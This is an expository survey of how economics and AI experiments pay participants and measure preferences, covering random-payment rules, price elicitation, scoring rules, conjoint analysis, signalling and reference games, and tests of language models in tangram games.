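When an experimenter pays for one randomly selected question, a truthful participant gets something at least as good as a participant who lied, whichever question is selected. In *Incentives in Experiments* (2018), Azrieli, Chambers and Healy proved that this rule is incentive compatible for any number of questions under an assumption called monotonicity, which means that people never choose a dominated gamble. One gamble dominates another if it gives at least as good a result whichever question is selected, and a better result for at least one question. If the experimenter assumes only monotonicity, this is essentially the only incentive compatible rule.

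Paying for every question requires a different assumption, that people prefer the bundle of their favourites from each question to any other bundle they could have chosen. This fails for goods that are useful only together, such as left and right shoes, and for vouchers when people like variety. An experimenter unwilling to make either assumption can ask only one question.

Three economists counted 59 experiments published in leading journals in 2011, of which 20 paid for every decision and eight paid for one decision chosen at random. Ohio State University now describes paying for one random decision as the accepted standard.

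Monotonicity can fail when participants treat the whole session as one large gamble. Someone who works out their overall chance of each prize across all the questions, and who does not follow expected utility theory, may prefer a different answer to a question than they would if it were the only one. Azrieli and colleagues think that few people do this calculation. They advise experimenters to keep decisions as separate as possible and to use physical devices such as dice to pick which decision determines payment.

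### Choices that seldom count

*Validated RIS* (Calford and Chakraborty, 2025) tested random payment on 1,003 people online. Participants made 24 choices in part A and one more in part B, not knowing that part B would repeat an earlier question. They knew from the start that only one part would pay, that each part was equally likely to be chosen, and that part A would pay for only one of its 24 choices. Shortly before part B, they learned which part counted. For about half of them it was part B, so their last choice decided the entire bonus. The same question in part A had only a 1 in 48 chance of counting.

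| Question | Answer counted | Repeated within part A | Repeated as the only choice that counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for certain, or an 80% chance of $7 | Safer option | 82% | 84% |
| A 25% chance of receiving one's pick from the question above | Safer option | 74% | 69% |
| A 25% chance of $5, or a 20% chance of $7 | Safer option | 54% | 75% |
| Which of two pictures has more black dots | Correct picture | 61% | 84% |

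Chance could explain the differences on the first two questions but not those on the last two. The dots are the easiest to interpret because a correct answer paid $6 and a wrong one $1, so everyone wanted to be correct. Participants spent a median of 20 seconds on the pictures in part A and 57 seconds in part B. In part A, an answer had a 1 in 48 chance of affecting their pay, so the extra $5 was worth about 10 cents to them. Many apparently decided that this was too little to justify counting the dots, so the payment lacked what Smith calls dominance.

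The shift in the third question matters for research on preferences because that question, together with the first, tests for the inconsistency that Ellis and Huang looked for in their lottery experiment. Under random payment, 59% of participants chose consistently across the two questions. When Calford and Chakraborty replaced the answers to the third question with answers from people for whom it alone counted, the figure rose to 69%. The size of the distortion is less certain than its existence. In a separate group who answered only one question in the whole experiment, 64% of those who got the third question took the safer option. This is closer to the result under random payment, but statistically compatible with 75%.

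Long lists of low-stakes choices can therefore make people look less predictable than they are. A consistency ceiling estimated from such a list will reflect carelessness that might disappear when someone spends their own money on a flight. A shorter list with larger prizes helps. Experimenters can also follow Calford and Chakraborty's design by ending the session with one repeated choice, which for some participants is the only one that pays.

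### Asking people to name a price

A choice between two flights shows which one a traveller prefers but not by how much. To find out what an item is worth to someone, economists often use a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. The participant owns the item and states the lowest price they would accept for it. A computer then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the asking price, the participant sells at the offered price; otherwise, they keep the item. The asking price determines whether the participant sells but has no effect on how much they receive for the sale.

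A seller has a card that the experimenter will exchange for $2. If she asks $3 and the offer is $2.50, she keeps the card, cashes it in for $2, and forgoes 50 cents. If she asks $1 and the offer is $1.50, she has to sell and loses 50 cents. No asking price does better than $2, because at $2 she accepts every offer above the card's value and refuses every offer below it.

These mistakes are cheap on average. If every offer from $0 to $6 is equally likely, asking $3 costs something only when the offer falls between $2 and $3. That happens one time in six, and the average loss is then 50 cents, so the expected cost is about 8 cents. In general, a seller with value v who asks b, when offers run from 0 to P, can expect to lose

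(b − v)² / 2P.

Halving the error cuts the cost to a quarter, so asking $2.50 costs about 2 cents. Participants therefore have almost no financial reason to notice small errors.

Cason and Plott (2012), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, used this procedure for the $2 card that so many of their participants mispriced. Only 16.7% asked for a price within 5 cents of $2. A seller who expects to receive their own asking price, as many apparently did, would count on earning b when the offer is high enough and $2 otherwise, for an average of

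2 × b/P + b × (1 − b/P),

which is highest at b = (2 + P)/2. The best price for someone with this misunderstanding is $3 when offers go up to $4, and $5 when they go up to $8. This would explain why asking prices rose with the maximum offer.

Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated the results but dispute the reason for the failure. When they tried closely related versions of the task, the misunderstanding that fitted the original data could not also explain what people did.

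Drichoutis and Nayga (2019), in *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load*, gave 269 students in Athens a card worth €5. Each student named an asking price and sold the card if a random offer of up to €8 met it. About half were paid the random offer, which makes €5 the best asking price. The others were paid their own asking price, which makes €6.50 the best. While deciding, the students had to remember either one letter or six. Drichoutis and Nayga found no sign that students in the first group thought they would be paid their own asking price. With six letters to remember, students in that group strayed further from €5, and their answers looked more like random picks. Students who scored well on a reasoning test were largely unaffected. The second group did about as well with six letters as with one.

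The disagreement matters to experimenters because better instructions may help people who have misread the rules, while people with too much to keep in mind need a simpler task. A participant who has to name a price for legroom while remembering eight assigned weights faces much the same difficulty as a student with six letters to remember.

In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy recommends a simpler format, the price list. Each row offers a choice between the item and a sum of money that rises from row to row. The experimenter draws one row at random and gives the participant whatever they chose in it. The incentives are the same as in the original procedure, but in each row the participant only has to decide whether they would rather have the item or, say, $2.50. For a ranking of several options, Healy suggests drawing two at random and giving the participant whichever they ranked higher.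 He also advises researchers who only want to predict one decision to present that decision and skip the general measure of risk or patience.

People can understand a pricing procedure and still name odd prices. Cason and Plott suggested that confusion about the procedure might also cause the endowment effect, the gap between buying and selling prices. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) tested this with a price list and found that the effect was still strong among participants who had priced an item of known value correctly and could calculate what their choices would earn. So a participant who shows they understand the procedure by passing a test with a $2 card may still name a price for a flight that doesn't match their choices between flights.

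### When explaining the payment makes answers worse

Experimenters sometimes need a probability from participants, such as how likely they think an assistant is to pick the right flight. The binarized scoring rule is a popular way to pay for these answers. Under this rule, the answer changes the participant's chance of winning a fixed prize. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested it in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* with a question that hardly anyone should get wrong. Participants knew the probability that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, and they had to state that probability. Someone who answered q would win $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue.

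If the true probability of red is p, the overall chance of winning is highest at q = p, and any other answer lowers it by (q − p)². With p = 0.8, a truthful participant has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. Answering 0.7 changes these chances to 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. The untruthful answer therefore lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, worth 8 cents. But it may look like a good trade on the screen, because the participant gives up five points if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue.

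All participants read that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. What else they learned about the payment varied between groups of about 60 students:

| Information about the payment | Wrong answers | Wrong answers when the probability was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No numbers except the $8 prize | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| The chances of winning for each possible answer | 41.5% | 52.8% |
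| The same chances and a calculator for combining them | 32.5% | 39.8% |

The students who were never shown their chances of winning did best, so the task itself cannot have been very confusing. Among those who were shown the chances but had no calculator, more than half of the wrong answers to the uneven questions lay between the true probability and 50%. One of these students explained that an answer of 50% gives a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn comes up. Another group learned their chances of winning only from feedback after each round, and their error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

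Danz and colleagues therefore argue that a rule should be incentive compatible in people's behaviour as well as in theory, and they propose two modest tests. Information about the payment should make answers more truthful, and people who see only the possible payments, without the question, should mostly pick the one that is supposed to be best. The binarized scoring rule failed both tests. The errors can also change a study's conclusions. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, they found the original result, that men were more confident than women, only when participants did not see the numbers behind the payment.

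This partly conflicts with Smith's condition that participants should understand how their payment depends on what they do. The students who did best still knew that honesty gave them the best chance of $8, which was the most useful fact about the payment. They could ask for the exact rule after the experiment, and only one of the 60 did. Telling participants truthfully that accuracy pays, and giving the formula to anyone who wants it, seems a reasonable compromise.

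Complicated payments may not be worth using in online experiments. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared the binarized scoring rule and a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure with simply asking people, without paying for accuracy. Both paid methods took participants more time and effort and produced larger errors than unpaid answers, with the binarized rule producing the largest. Being good with probabilities helped participants under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak version but not under the binarized rule. An earlier comparison, *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021), found no difference in average accuracy between these two methods and a flat fee.

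Part of the trouble is that participants have to state a number. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compared stating a number with a clock version of the same method. With enough naive participants, the clock measured beliefs more accurately, partly because people were more likely to use the best strategy. But Cox and Grether found that bored participants dropped out of their clock auction early.

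Most of this evidence concerns probabilities that the experimenter supplied. People have little reason to misreport a probability they have just read, but they may have reasons to misdescribe their own tastes, such as wanting to seem thrifty or healthy. Unpaid answers may therefore work less well for preferences than they have for urns.

### Paying with the product itself

Market researchers have compared paid and unpaid choices for products that people actually want. They use conjoint analysis, in which people choose between products with different features and the researcher estimates from those choices how much each feature matters (θ). Most conjoint studies are hypothetical, so participants don't have to eat or pay for what they pick.

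Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005), in *Incentive-aligned Conjoint Analysis*, gave participants a reason to choose as they would in a shop. The simplest way is to pick one question at random and give the participant the product they chose. In a study with snacks, Ding and colleagues used participants' earlier choices to predict new ones. For the top two choices, the predictions were right 36% of the time when the earlier choices had consequences and 16% when they were hypothetical. The two groups differed in how they had made the earlier choices, so the gain came from better evidence rather than a better prediction method.

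Giving participants the product they chose is practical for snacks but harder for flights or electronics, where a study may describe dozens of combinations that nobody sells. Ding (2007), in *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis*, showed how to do it with a single real product. The researcher uses a participant's answers to calculate what that product is worth to them, and that value determines whether they buy it at a random price. A participant who exaggerates how much they like a feature may have to buy the product for more than it is worth to them. In a test with iPod packages, this method predicted purchases substantially better than the standard one.

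Ding's procedure is hard for many people to follow and requires an estimate of how much participants value money. *A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments* proposes an alternative for researchers who have several real products. The researchers use a participant's choices to infer how that person would rank the products, and the ranking determines which one the person receives. This method also predicted choices much better than hypothetical questions did.

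These results are compatible with the online experiments in which payment did not help. A participant who will receive the snack they choose does not need to understand a formula, because the best strategy is to pick the snack they want. The evidence supports giving people consequences they can grasp at once much more strongly than it supports rules where they need algebra to see that answering truthfully is their best strategy.

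### Paying people when an AI chooses for them

Before measuring participants' own preferences, an experimenter should use the same screen to measure a value the experimenter already knows. If participants are going to price extra legroom, they can start by pricing a token worth $2. The share who come within a few cents of $2 shows how far to trust the other prices. Without this check, an experimenter might blame the AI for errors in the measured preferences. If participants ask $3 for things worth $2 to them, an AI that has inferred their preferences perfectly will appear to underestimate every value.

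Comprehension questions can identify some of the people who would get the task wrong. Calford and Chakraborty gave participants two attempts to answer questions about the options and the payment, and excluded anyone who did not get them all right. Asking what would happen in a specific case ("You ask $3 and the offer is $2.50. What do you receive?") is better than asking whether the rules are clear. Clearer instructions and rewards for correct quiz answers can reduce mistakes, but some participants will still make them.

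The AI's decisions should also affect what the participant earns, since a flat fee gives people no financial reason to describe their tastes well. The ranking-based conjoint method suggests a solution if the AI takes the researcher's place. The participant receives the option the AI picks for them, or its cash value if the experiment assigned their preference. Ellis and Huang did this with lotteries.

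However, this payment rewards participants for getting good decisions out of the AI, and a truthful description may not be the best way to do that. If an assistant gives legroom only half the importance that users say it has, a participant who notices this should claim to care about legroom twice as much as they do. The message then gets them a better decision by misstating their preference, much as the person in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game made one paperclip and one staple despite slightly preferring two staples. The experimenter therefore should not treat messages to the AI as the true preference. Held-out choices are a better measure of it, provided that the participant gets what they choose and the AI never sees the choices.

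The experimenter can put the held-out choices and the AI's decisions into one pool and pay for a single random draw from it. Paying for one of each would bring back the problem with the shoes, since a participant who expects the AI to pick something safe might take more risk in their own choices. The pool shouldn't be too large. With ten held-out choices and ten AI decisions, a $5 difference between two options has an expected value of only 25 cents when the participant makes a choice.

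Participants should not earn a bonus when the AI predicts their choices correctly, because the bonus rewards them for becoming easy to predict, even though it might also encourage clear communication. Some market researchers have paid people this way, according to how many of their choices a model predicts. Suppose a late flight is worth $4.00 to a participant and the cheapest flight $3.60, and a correct prediction earns them another $1. If the participant expects the AI to predict the cheapest flight, choosing it brings $4.60 and choosing the flight they prefer brings $4.00, so they choose the cheapest flight and make the prediction correct. If a person plays the assistant, the experimenter can pay that person for accurate predictions, as long as the participant doesn't share in the reward.

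## Reference games and signalling games as ways to convey a preference

Participants who benefit from an assistant's good decisions still have to communicate their preference to it, usually in words. For this, experimenters have borrowed signalling games and reference games, in which one player knows something that another has to act on. Philosophers devised signalling games to study how signals acquire meanings, and psychologists devised reference games to study how listeners work out which object a speaker has in mind. A pair can play either game perfectly without the listener learning what the speaker wants.

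### Signals that leave the preference hidden

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the signalling game in 1969. A sender knows which of several states the world is in, but a receiver does not. The sender chooses from a fixed set of signals that have no meaning of their own. The receiver sees the signal and takes an action, and both players win if the action suits the state. With two states, two signals and two actions, they always win if the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver responds correctly to both. Either signal can stand for either state. Lewis called such an arrangement a signalling system.

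The players can also get stuck in a pooling equilibrium, where the sender gives the same signal in every state and the receiver takes whatever action is best on average. The sender can't do better alone because the receiver would ignore a different signal, and the receiver can't learn anything from a signal that never varies. With more than two states, there can also be partial pooling, where some states have their own signals and others share one.

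In an experiment on preferences, the hidden state is θ. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model AI assistance this way. The person's messages are preferences between options, and the assistant uses them to learn the person's utility function before acting. They show that in several variants of the game the person has no incentive to lie. But people with different preferences can still pool on the same truthful message, as when the airline loyalist, the late riser and the early riser all ask for "the JetBlue flight".

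A reference game is a signalling game about objects. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) describes a form in which the sender and receiver see the same candidates, but only the sender knows which one is the target. The sender sends a limited signal, and the receiver tries to pick the target. When a traveller requests a flight, the target is the flight they want, so the request is part of both a reference game about the flight and a signalling game about the traveller's preference. If the three travellers all ask for "the JetBlue flight", the assistant picks the right flight every time but doesn't learn which of them it is serving.

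### Messages between players with different aims

In Lewis's signalling games, the players want the same thing. Suppose instead that an employee knows how much comfort a work trip requires, a number t between 0 and 1, and the company's booking agent decides how much comfort to pay for. The agent wants to provide exactly t, but the employee wants t + 0.05. Each loses the square of the difference between the comfort provided and the comfort they want. Every t is equally likely, and the agent cannot check what the employee says.

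If the agent believed every number, an employee with t = 0.40 would say 0.45. An agent who expected this would subtract 0.05, the employee would add more, and exact numbers would stop being believable. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains t. In this example there can be at most three:

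| Comfort the trip requires | Message | Comfort the agent provides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.13 | "A little" | 0.07 |
| 0.13 to 0.47 | "Some" | 0.30 |
| 0.47 to 1 | "A lot" | 0.73 |

The agent provides the middle of each interval. An employee at the boundary of 0.47 would like 0.52, which is halfway between 0.30 and 0.73, and so has no reason to prefer either message. If b is the difference between what the two players want, an equilibrium with N intervals exists only when

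2N(N − 1)b < 1.

Doubling b to 0.10 leaves two possible messages, and at 0.25 the employee can convey nothing. Sobel and Crawford proved, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better on average as the players' preferences become more similar. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected part of the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.)

A vague message can therefore mean that a participant struggled to put a preference into words or had an incentive to be vague. Paying both players for the same outcome removes that incentive. If the person playing the assistant earned a commission on expensive tickets, travellers would benefit from hiding how much they were willing to pay, and an AI learning from their messages would look worse at inference than it is. Shared pay doesn't guarantee informative messages, though, because pooling remains an equilibrium even when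 the players' interests are identical.

### Inferring why a speaker chose a word

Listeners can get more from a message than its literal meaning if they consider what else the speaker could have said. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned this idea into a formula, now known as the rational speech act model. Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on the table, and a speaker who may use only one word says "blue". The word describes both blue objects, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else, so the speaker more likely meant the blue square.

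The model assumes that speakers favour specific words. If |w| is the number of objects that a word w fits, the probability that a speaker uses w for object r is

P(w | r) = (1/|w|) ÷ the sum of 1/|w′| over all the words w′ that fit r.

To refer to the blue square, the speaker uses "blue" and "square" half the time each, because each word fits two objects. To refer to the blue circle, the speaker says "blue" only a third of the time, because "circle" is twice as specific. A listener who hears "blue" applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of that word for each object by how likely the speaker was to refer to that object in the first place. If the objects were equally likely, the probability that the speaker meant the blue square is ½ ÷ (½ + ⅓) = 0.6.

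Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people online. Of these, 206 bet on which word a speaker would use for an object, and 263 bet on which object a speaker meant by a word. The other 276 bet on the object after hearing a word they didn't know, which measured how much each object stood out. The model's predictions correlated with the bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners.

Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) points out that the word fitted only one object in about a third of the original items, and that reasoning could not resolve the ambiguity in about 40%. Reasoning about the speaker could identify the target in only about 17%. Across three new experiments, the model fitted listeners' choices no better than a literal-listener model, which uses only the word's meaning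 and how much each object stands out. In an earlier replication that Sikos and colleagues discuss, 64% of the people who heard "green" chose the object that the reasoning favours, but only 35% of those who heard "circle" did. The rest of the people who heard "circle" chose a more conspicuous circle.

Sikos and colleagues conclude that speakers in these brief online games choose informative words, but listeners seldom take that into account. This is fairly good news for an experiment with a human traveller and an AI assistant, because the model only has to be right about the speaker. The choice of test items is a bigger problem. An AI that read every word literally would have done well on most of Frank and Goodman's items, so a designer should count how many items require more than a literal reading.

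### The right flight without the reason

Suppose a traveller wants a $450 JetBlue flight, and the alternatives are two Delta flights at about $300 each. At the start, the assistant considers it equally likely that the traveller likes JetBlue or likes expensive flights. The traveller might like expensive flights because an employer is paying and those flights tend to be more comfortable. Either word, "JetBlue" or "expensive", is enough to identify the flight.

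A speaker who cares only about the target has no reason to favour either word and says "JetBlue" half the time, whatever the preference. Hearing "JetBlue" therefore lets the assistant book the right flight but leaves the two explanations at 50:50.

Now suppose the traveller gives half the weight to identifying the flight and half to describing the preference. When describing their preference, a traveller who likes JetBlue says "JetBlue" with probability 0.9, and one who likes expensive flights says it with probability 0.1.

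| Probability of saying "JetBlue" | Likes JetBlue | Likes expensive flights |
|---|---|---|
| To identify the flight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| To describe the preference | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Half the weight on each | 0.7 | 0.3 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the traveller likes JetBlue is now 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.7. Lin and colleagues built their flight-booking system on a mixture of this kind,

P(message | θ) = α × P(message to identify the flight | θ) + (1 − α) × P(message to describe the preference | θ),

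where α is the weight on identifying the flight.

The answer of 0.7 depends on α, which the assistant cannot observe. If α is 1, the probability stays at 0.5, and if α is 0, it rises to 0.9. The error from a wrong assumption about α grows with every message. If a traveller names the airline out of habit and the assistant assumes α is 0.5, then after five such requests, treated as independent evidence, the assistant will be almost 99% sure that the traveller likes JetBlue, even though the requests are no evidence of that. To estimate α, an experimenter can assign some participants a liking for expensive flights and offer them a JetBlue flight that is also the most expensive. How often they say "JetBlue" shows how often people name an airline only to identify the flight.

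### The FlightPref experiment

Lin and colleagues collected such messages in a game called FlightPref. They paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and each pair played six games of six rounds. In each game, one worker played a customer and saw eight weights for features such as airline, price and number of stops. Each weight was chosen at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, which allows 390,625 possible customers. Lin and colleagues told workers to pretend these were their real flight preferences.

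In the first round, both players saw three flights and the customer described the best one. In each later round they saw three new flights, and the assistant could either guess which one the customer wanted or ask for another message. After a wrong guess, the customer also had to write a new message. Both players gained 25 points for a correct guess, lost 100 for a wrong one, and lost 20 each time the assistant asked for a message. Workers earned $4 for about half an hour, plus 20 cents for every 25 points. Since the players shared the points, customers had no reason to be vague, and expecting later rounds gave them a reason to explain themselves.

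The 813 games produced 2,568 messages. Some did little more than identify a flight ("i like the flight that is $64"). Others described a preference ("anything but american"), and many did some of both ("one stop that is short").

Lin and colleagues compared three ways to infer the weights from these messages. Action-only inference (α = 1) works out which flight the customer means and then which weights would make that flight the best. Reward-only inference (α = 0) infers the weights directly from the words and ignores the flights on offer. The combined system sets α to 0.5. All three used BERT, a language model from 2018, to process the messages. They then used the inferred weights to choose from the 1,000 new sets of flights, without messages, and compared the results with those of oracles given the exact values of some weights and no information about the rest.

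| Method | Best flight chosen in new sets |
|---|---|
| Oracle that knows one weight | 43.0% |
| Oracle that knows two weights | 51.5% |
| Action-only inference | 52.8% |
| Reward-only inference | 57.8% |
| Combined inference | 59.1% |
| Oracle that knows three weights | 60.2% |
| Oracle that knows four weights | 64.7% |

Knowing which flight a customer wanted helped about as much as knowing two of the eight weights. The customer's words alone helped more, and adding the flight to them raised accuracy by only 1.3 points. This is partly because most games had few rounds to learn from. Customers tended to keep mentioning the same striking features, while each new set of flights required a new comparison, so inference from flight choices alone improved more steadily over the rounds.

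A fixed α also reduced the system's accuracy somewhat. Choosing the better of action-only and reward-only inference in each round, with hindsight, would have raised accuracy to 62.9%. Messages such as "the cheaper the better" suited action-only inference, and long lists of likes and dislikes suited reward-only inference, but the system always gave both kinds of evidence equal weight. It also treated successive messages as independent, despite the repetition.

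Modelling the speaker did help. Two versions that inferred the weights directly from the words, without calculating what else a customer might have said, scored 53.6% and 52.7%. The system also did better when the researchers left out the messages whose flight it had misidentified. An experimenter can separate errors in identifying the flight from errors in inferring the preference by having customers click on the flight they want as well as describe it.

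The 1,000 silent sets are the best part of the design, because an assistant can't get them right by understanding a request. Unfortunately, the human assistants chose only from the next set in their own game, so there is no human score to compare with the 59.1%. The oracles are also an awkward baseline, since they show how much partial knowledge of the weights would help but not how much the messages revealed. Later flight tasks use an ideal observer to measure that.

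### When to guess and when to ask

FlightPref's assistants had to decide whether they knew enough to guess. If the probability of being right is p, a guess earns on average

25p − 100(1 − p) = 125p − 100 points.

Let p be the probability that the assistant's guess is correct. If asking ends the round with a loss of 20 points, guessing is better when 125p − 100 > −20, or p > 0.64. If the assistant can still choose a flight after hearing the customer's answer and collect 25 points, asking earns 5 points overall, and guessing is better only when p > 0.84. It is unclear from the published scoring which rule applied. Under either rule, an assistant that is right 59.1% of the time loses an average of about 26 points per guess, so it should usually ask and guess only on sets where it is unusually confident.

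These figures leave out the new message's value in later rounds, which makes asking more attractive early in a game. They also apply only to players who want as many points as possible, and a cautious worker may keep asking well beyond 84%.

The penalties therefore determine what data an experimenter collects. Suppose asking ends the round and a wrong guess loses 25 points instead of 100. Guessing is then better whenever p, the chance of being right, is above 0.10. Even blind guessing is right a third of the time, so no sensible assistant would ask, and customers would write again only after mistakes. With a heavy penalty, assistants ask so often that the experimenter collects many messages but few guesses. To measure inference in either case, the experimenter can have the assistant make a private prediction in every round before deciding whether to ask.

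The number of rounds also affects what speakers write. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, asked people to play a guide who advises tourists picking mushrooms. Each mushroom's value depended on its colour and texture. A guide could give an instruction (pick the spotted red one) or a description (spots are worth +1). The researchers varied the horizon H, the number of choices the tourist would make, and modelled guides as choosing the message with the highest value of

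(1/H) × reward from the present choice + (1 − 1/H) × average reward from future choices.

Sumers and colleagues kept data from 99 participants, who each advised 28 tourists. As the model predicts, participants mostly gave instructions when the tourist had one choice and descriptions when the tourist had two or four. The researchers then compared listeners by how much their inferences would earn per choice in new mushroom patches, where someone who knew all the values would earn 1.75. A literal listener earned 0.79. Two listeners that assumed the same horizon for every message earned 0.83 and 0.91, one that was given the true horizon earned 0.93, and one that inferred the horizon and the values together earned 0.94.

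The horizon plays much the same role as α, so these results suggest that an assistant doesn't have to know in advance whether a person is giving an order or explaining a preference, because the form of the message is a clue. However, guides picked their messages from menus of 9 instructions and 16 descriptions, so the listener could calculate the probability of every possible message, which is impossible to do exactly for free text.

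The guides were also more honest than the model predicted. Exaggerating the value of spots would sometimes have led tourists to better mushrooms, but the guides regularly chose the true description. This is some evidence that people won't overstate their tastes to get better results from an assistant, although these guides received no feedback and so couldn't have noticed that exaggerating helped.

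### Winning with meaningless codes

When two programs learn to play a reference game together, they can win with a code that barely reflects what a person would see in the objects. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) demonstrated this with two small neural networks. The sender received a pair of photographs, with the target identified, and sent one of 100 symbols. The receiver used the symbol to choose between the photographs, and both networks were rewarded when the choice was right.

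In the easier version, both networks saw the same two photographs. In the harder one, the receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of thing. If the sender's target was a beaver, for example, the receiver had to pick the photograph of a different beaver. This was meant to encourage symbols that mean something like "beaver". Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise, which contains no recognizable objects.

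| Training | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| With different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Guessing would score 50%. The networks that had trained with different photographs did slightly better on noise than on the game they had trained for, so they were evidently comparing low-level properties of the images. Their internal representations of the photographs also correlated almost perfectly with each other (0.98) but only loosely with the original image data (0.33), which groups similar objects together.

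Bouchacourt and Baroni also swapped the target within pairs of noise images, and the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. They take this as a sign that the symbols compare the two images rather than describe either one. But a code that named the target would often change too, so the agents' success on noise images is stronger evidence.

Similarly, two programs trained together to book flights might settle on a symbol for "the flight whose price ends in the higher digit". They would book the right flight nearly every time without the assistant learning anything about the traveller. Shared rewards don't prevent this, because the code earns both programs the reward.

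Language models start with human vocabulary, so they are less likely to invent a code when they can talk, but they can invent one when they have to. In *From Signals to Structure*, language models had to agree on meanings for arbitrary signals, and their success depended on how they stored past rounds. Models with a private notebook benefited from having more signals than they needed. Models that saw only a limited number of recent rounds did best with a moderate number of signals and got worse with more. An experimenter who compares AI systems should therefore give them the same kind of memory, because otherwise a system that forgets earlier rounds may seem bad at inference.

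### Language models in reference games

Most recent reference games for AI use tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes. Few tangrams have an obvious name, so players have to invent descriptions. They begin with long ones and shorten them as they play, until "the ice skater" or "the batman" is enough. Psychologists call these temporary agreements between partners about what to call a figure conceptual pacts.

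In one experiment that *TRACE* (2026) summarises, pairs of people improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, while pairs of AI models from 2024 and 2025 failed to form comparable conventions. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) reports 150 games in which models played with copies of themselves. A high score did not indicate that the players had built a shared understanding the way people do.

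In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of pairs over 50 rounds with ten tangrams. The players took turns describing a tangram, and after each round both learned whether the choice was right. The AI was GPT-5, a 2025 model.

| Pair | Accuracy in the first ten rounds | Accuracy in the last ten | Words per description by the end |
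|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 |

Pairs of GPT-5 copies ended up communicating more accurately than pairs of people, but GPT-5 and a person never communicated well. People mostly described what a figure resembled, while GPT-5 mostly described the figure's geometry. When Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to be brief and use comparisons, its messages to people became as short as a person's and accuracy improved a little, but pairs of people remained much more accurate. The researchers suspect that people and models interpret the figures differently. A near-perfect score between two copies of a model is therefore poor evidence that the model would understand a person.

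Copies of a model don't always succeed with each other either. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs put pictures of 12 baskets in order four times, with the same partner giving the descriptions throughout. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points a round for pairs of people and fell by 5.3 for pairs of GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy fell by 15.3 points a round. Zeng and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's built-in reasoning so that it would reply quickly, and prompted it to reason before each message or move. Jones and colleagues set GPT-5's built-in reasoning to low. The pictures and roles also differed, so it's unclear which difference explains why copies improved in one experiment and declined in the other.

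### Changing the partner, the options and the words

An experimenter can test whether a pair relies on a private convention by changing one part of the game at a time. The simplest change is to give the speaker's latest messages to a newcomer. If the original partner understands them and the newcomer does not, the messages depend on something the pair share. The experimenter can then show the newcomer the earlier conversation. If the newcomer now understands the messages, the newcomer has learned the convention from that conversation. Otherwise, the pair may be using a code they acquired in training.

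The newcomer has to be good at using such a record. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (2025) tested people and openly available models on single rounds from longer games, varying how much of the earlier conversation they saw, in what order, and whether it was relevant. Without relevant context, the models did better than chance but substantially worse than people. An AI newcomer may therefore fail because of its own limits, so a human newcomer makes a useful comparison.

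Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, used recorded tangram games played by 42 pairs of people and 45 pairs of GPT-5 players. They created artificial pairs by matching rounds from different pairs who had described the same figure at a similar stage. The players in these artificial pairs had experience of the figure but had never spoken to each other. Among people, real partners shared wording in about one turn in five, while artificial partners rarely shared any. With GPT-5, both real and artificial partners shared wording in 98% of turns.

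GPT-5 succeeded in 95% of rounds, so poor communication doesn't explain this result. Its messages were about eight times as long as people's, and two long descriptions of the same figure are bound to share some words. The comparison is limited because GPT-5's games were shorter and all used pictures from a single human session. It still shows that experimenters can't treat shared wording as a sign that an assistant has adapted to someone. An assistant that mentions "late departures" to a traveller who has brought them up might well use the same phrase with everyone.

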